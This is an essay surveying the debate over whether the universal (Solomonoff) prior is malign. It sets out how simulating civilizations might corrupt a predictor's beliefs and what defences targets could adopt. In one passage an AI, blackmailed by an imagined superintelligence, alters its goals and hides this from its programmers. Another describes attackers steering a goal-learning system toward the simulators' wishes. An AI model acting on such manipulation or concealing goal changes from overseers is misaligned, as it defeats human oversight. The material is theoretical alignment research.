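Commenters on *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* disagreed about whether attackers could send anything useful this way. One argued that a civilization that can see its own future can always do the opposite, so the only consistent prediction is a coin toss and the message is noise. If the civilization instead cooperates with the prediction, many outcomes are consistent and nothing in the setup determines which one the oracle will choose. Another commenter replied that the prediction could still carry information, because if a civilization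 has 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent, the oracle has conveyed 99 bits. The first commenter accepted that predictions can be informative even when each side's action depends on the other's, but thought that settling the question would require a proper mathematical model.

Attackers have good reason to cooperate with the oracle, because they gain only if the target can predict them. Random answers would therefore be less of a problem for them than for a civilization trying to surprise somebody. But the attackers would still have to work out which of the consistent outcomes the target expects.

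### The wish to survive

Cohen estimates that 31 in 32 civilizations would control their output only to avoid being shut down, which implies that most of them would keep it accurate.

He supports this with a point about politics inside the civilization. Suppose one inhabitant in a thousand wants to influence the universal prior. The other 999 have little interest in this, but someone could probably persuade them to help keep their world running. They would be far less likely to support a group that proposed to end the world at exactly the right moment in the hope of improving a universe nobody had ever seen.

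Civilizations that want to survive would also reproduce the target's data, but unlike attackers, they would never make the false prediction. By Cohen's figure, they outweigh the attackers 31 to 1, so the attackers can hold at most about 3% of the target's belief. This protects the target's predictions much better than it deters an attack. In the original example, attackers who were otherwise 10 bits ahead would still expect a return of about 300,000 times their cost.

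The risk of being shut down could deter attackers much more than the cost of the attack itself. Let u be the probability that a target is running the civilization's program and would stop it after a false prediction. If the civilization would then lose everything, deception adds a fraction u of its resources to the expected cost. In the original example, complete control of the targets' beliefs is worth 1% of the attackers' resources, so deception isn't worthwhile if u is 1% or more. Even a u of one in a million is a thousand times the cost of the attack, and it reduces the longest profitable trail from 23 bits to 13.

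Christiano replied that nobody runs the program, so nobody can shut it down, which would make u zero. Cohen thought this metaphysical point was a side issue and didn't answer it. His leading view is that our universe has no output and exists for some other reason. Inhabitants who believed this about their own universe would have no reason to protect or corrupt its output.

The two motives depend on different kinds of target. Attackers can be confident that their behaviour matters if the target runs their program, but they also have the most to lose from a false prediction in that case. If the target only reasons about them, they can lie without endangering themselves, but they have less reason to think the lie will reach anyone. A civilization that can't tell which kind of target it faces has to allow for both a low r and some risk of being shut down.

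### Wyeth's conditions

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth calls the attackers' universe Adversaria and the target's universe Predictoria. He lists six conditions that Adversaria must meet. The last column of the table relates each one to the break-even condition, a connection Wyeth doesn't make.

| Adversaria must | Wyeth's reason or comment | Quantity affected |
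|---|---|---|
| Have a short description | Its weight in the prior depends on this | s |
| Evolve intelligent life | A program that had to spell out what intelligence is could point to the target's predictor in fewer bits | s |
| Evolve it fairly quickly | Pointing to simulations at a very late time may take too many bits | s |
| Care very much about influencing other universes | This may be a philosophical mistake | v |
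| Have a lot of computing power within reach | It has to run the simulations | c |
| Possibly coordinate with similar universes | They may find it hard to reason about each other | s and c |

Wyeth credits the third condition to Abram Demski, who also works on the theory of agents. Xu's suggestion that attackers wait for a round number of ticks is one possible answer, since a very late time can have a short description. But the civilization also has to be sending the right data at that time. Wyeth thinks simple ways around the problem tend to conflict with the second condition. For example, a program that waits until intelligent life appears needs a description of intelligence.

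An attack can fail the fourth condition even if the attackers would dominate every target's belief. The original example assumed that the attackers value control of all the targets as much as everything they own. If they value that control at less than a ten-millionth of their resources, the attack uses more than it can gain, however large a share of the targets' posterior they capture. Wyeth suspects that caring about all mathematically possible universes is a mistake, but leaves the argument for another occasion.

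He adds that Predictoria must be computable, and preferably simple, and that its people must be able to reason about Adversaria. The second condition affects r. Since the universal prior is uncomputable, they can probably reason about Adversaria only approximately, and they may be wrong about what its inhabitants do.

A commenter on the post suggested that an Adversaria might arise in Predictoria's own future and avoid much of this work by reusing the records of what people had fed to their predictor. It would know the data exactly and need no simulations, so c could be very small. Its motive is harder to understand, because the decision it wants to influence lies in its own past and it already knows what happened.

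Wyeth concludes that the Adversaria hypothesis doesn't have a large advantage over the alternatives even if Adversaria meets every condition. The target's data could in principle have come from inside a star or a random cloud of dust, so the honest hypothesis needs bits to specify that the data came from a thinking being's sensors. The Adversaria hypothesis saves most of those bits because Adversaria's inhabitants are interested only in decision makers, but it has to include Adversaria's physics. Wyeth isn't sure which takes more bits, but he thinks locating the sensors can't take many more than describing Adversaria's physics. Intelligent life spreads throughout Adversaria, so a program that already contains its physics should need few extra bits to describe intelligence.

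He also expects Adversaria to lose weight over time. The target doesn't know when the simulators will interfere, so it spreads the attackers' weight over many important moments. Each time one passes normally, the target can rule out the programs that would have interfered then. If the weight is divided equally among 1,000 such moments, the attackers have lost 90% of it, or about 3.3 bits, after 900 have passed normally.

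These moments also become rarer. Wyeth assumes that an important moment has a short description, and the number of short descriptions is limited. For example, descriptions of 20 bits or fewer can pick out at most about 2 million moments in all of history. A target should therefore eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. Wyeth concedes that this could take a very long time, and that fear of Adversaria might influence the target for many years, especially around important decisions. Simulators who kept starting new copies from the target's latest data, as Wei Dai proposes, would avoid much of the loss.

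Wyeth's guess is that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and he doesn't know whether the question has any bearing on alignment. His post, dated 4 April 2025, was still the newest entry on the index page *Malign Prior Arguments* in mid-2026. Three later posts from 2025 link to it without appearing on that page. Their titles are *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, *Legitimate Deliberation* and *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*

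### Targets that stop using the prior

Targets can reduce the attackers' reward by changing their own behaviour, most simply by not using the universal prior. If every civilization stopped using it, as in the symmetrical situation Xu describes in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, K would be zero.

Partial abstention might not reduce the attackers' reward. If 999 in every 1,000 targets stop using the prior, attackers can shift the weight they had assigned to those targets onto the rest, gaining about 10 bits at each. As long as they still trail the honest hypothesis, their total expected gain stays about the same, and anyone who continues to use the prior faces a stronger attack. But if their best rival is the direct program, which would concentrate on the remaining targets in the same way, the attackers' share at each doesn't change and their total gain falls by a factor of 1,000.

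Nostalgebraist raises a different symmetry problem in the comments on his post. If all of reality consists of computable universes, distributed roughly according to the universal prior, the attackers are in the same position as their targets. Both are trying to work out which program they live in. By attacking, a civilization spends scarce resources to make reality more confusing for beings like itself. He asks why anyone would agree to such a bad arrangement.

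An attack is worthwhile only if the attackers differ from their targets in some relevant way. Some versions of the argument assume that the target has access to the uncomputable prior while the attackers live inside ordinary programs. Nostalgebraist thinks these versions fail for the reasons he gives about prediction. A difference in simplicity might be enough. A civilization that takes 60 bits to specify has little to fear from one that takes 90, on machines where those lengths apply, and could attack without expecting an equal attack in return. But it would have to know that no reasoner in its own universe uses a machine that favours another civilization.

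Giving up the formal prior may not be enough to prevent an attack, because Kosoy's conditions for an attack don't require it. One condition is that the reasoner can work out what kinds of civilization simple universes contain. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends designing the first advanced AI systems so that they don't think about alien civilizations at all, since no known task for a system with limited goals requires it. Attackers can't influence a system that has no beliefs about them, so r would be zero.

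The same page warns that a system might imagine a superintelligence that blackmails it, threatening to do something terrible unless the system changes its own goals and hides the change from its programmers. The page concedes that the ban would be hard to enforce, because a capable system would naturally consider aliens when asked, for example, why astronomers have found no sign of them.

A commenter on the page found the concern unconvincing. He argued that a system with that much computing power would already be thinking about how to think, so its builders would have to ensure that it could judge its own robustness anyway. The reply was that the danger is greatest for a system whose goals keep it from using most of its abilities. Such a system could contain a model of something smaller and hostile that lacks the same restraint.

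### Targets that refuse to be moved

A target could also keep its method of prediction and adopt a policy of never doing what simulators want. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that malign priors may be a problem for decision theory more than for belief. Simulators will try to influence the target only if it would respond. If they can predict that it won't, they gain nothing by simulating it, so v in the break-even condition falls to zero and the target is right to ignore them.

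Another commenter replied that an agent needs beliefs before it can refuse anything, because choosing an action requires a model of its situation, and that model comes from the prior. The agent can't decide to ignore its beliefs on the grounds that they are meant to manipulate it, because the suspicion of manipulation is itself a belief.

The first commenter answered that the probability of being in a simulation should depend on the agent's policy. It is high if the agent would respond to the simulators and zero if it wouldn't, because then they wouldn't run the simulation. The critic didn't understand what it would mean for an agent to ignore the simulation. The agent can't see any simulators, he said. It only finds that its model of the world has begun to predict disaster after most of the actions it could take.

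The critic's objection is strongest when the attack is a false prediction that looks like an ordinary fact. An agent can resolve not to obey threats, but if it expects a bridge to collapse, it can't tell that this is the expectation it should reject. Refusal is more useful against attackers who reveal what they want. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post describes a predictor that expects the universe to be destroyed within five minutes unless its owner performs a series of actions that happen to rewrite the owner's goals. He thinks only a naive predictor would accept this, and that a capable reasoner with a good decision theory would reject such hypotheses, as people do.

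Wyeth was less worried about agents that follow causal decision theory. In his view, they respond only to the universe they believe they are in and don't bargain with universes that merely have more weight. Another participant objected that simulators can influence such an agent without any bargain. Suppose they run enough copies that 99.9% of the agent's instances are simulated, and they reward each copy that does what they want. The agent would then obey, because it is probably one of the copies and would be rewarded for obeying.

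Wyeth replied that a trillion simulations don't have a trillion times the weight of one, and that an agent can learn from broken promises. He noted that threats might remain credible longer than promises, since an agent that always obeys never finds out whether the punishment was real. The other participant answered that the lesson may come too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as handing over power. Attackers would prefer to target decisions of this kind.

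### Targets that weigh decisions by their stakes

Matolcsi thinks the main mistake in his story about the Oracle was to ask for probabilities. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, he argues that the humans should have cared about the expected value of their decision, which depends on the stakes in each case as well as its probability. If they are in the real world, large parts of the universe depend on where the border with the aliens runs. If they are in a simulation, they control only the small amount of computation the simulators allotted to them.

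He applies the same reasoning to himself. He considers it fairly likely that he is in a short simulation, and that a message thanking him for his work will appear in the sky before it ends. Yet he wouldn't accept a friend's $100 bet on the message, because money would be worthless if the simulation were about to stop. He makes nearly all his decisions as if he lived in the real world, even though he doubts that he does.

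A target that weighs decisions by their stakes can greatly reduce the attackers' odds. If a simulated decision controls one trillionth of what the real one controls, this weighting divides those odds by a trillion, equivalent to losing about 40 bits.

| Attackers' lead in belief | Position after weighting by stakes | Does the attack pay in the original example? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 30 bits behind | No |
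| 20 bits | 20 bits behind | Yes |
| 40 bits | about even | Yes |
| 100 bits | 60 bits ahead | Yes |

An attack with a 10-bit lead would return 10 million times its cost if the target acted on probabilities alone, but only about 1% of its cost once the target also weighs the stakes. A lead of a hundred bits, which Kosoy thinks a short bridge rule might provide, would be more than enough to offset this reduction.

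Attackers might respond by making more depend on what happens inside the simulation. Matolcsi accepts that some simulations may be very large, and that simulators could reward the people in them with resources from the outer universe. He doesn't think this matters much, since real universes together should contain far more than the simulations inside them.

It could still change the calculation for a particular attack. Suppose the attackers have a 10-bit lead and pay each simulated target that cooperates with a millionth of their own resources, in a simulation where those resources are worth as much as the same amount in the target's universe. With a single target, the weighted odds rise to about 1 in 1,000, the expected gain to about a hundred-thousandth of the attackers' resources, and the cost to about a millionth. The expected gain again exceeds the cost, by a factor of about 10, but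 the attack now resembles a purchase. A commenter on Wyeth's post describes malign priors as an offer to trade a small share of the attackers' universe for all of the target's. The trade may be fair if the prior gives the attackers' universe the weight it deserves, but the target gives up far too much if the prior exaggerates that weight.

Weighting by stakes requires a way to compare amounts in different universes. Matolcsi points out that the comparison is undefined if reality is infinite, because there are infinitely many real decisions and infinitely many simulated ones. Someone has to choose a measure that makes the totals finite. A measure based on description length gives more weight to events in simple universes, which could restore some of the attackers' advantage.

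The method also requires the target to know what it values. In a separate exchange about Christiano's argument, a participant agreed that an agent with a known goal can disregard simulations in which little is at stake. But an AI system that is still learning its goal from people's behaviour can't yet judge what is at stake, and attackers would focus on that learning process. They might convince it that the people it observes are simulated imitations whose real wishes are those of the simulators.

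Another participant asked why the system couldn't act as if it were outside any simulation until it had finished learning. For that, its designers would have to tell it exactly which hypotheses count as simulations, and nobody in the exchange knew how to write such a rule.
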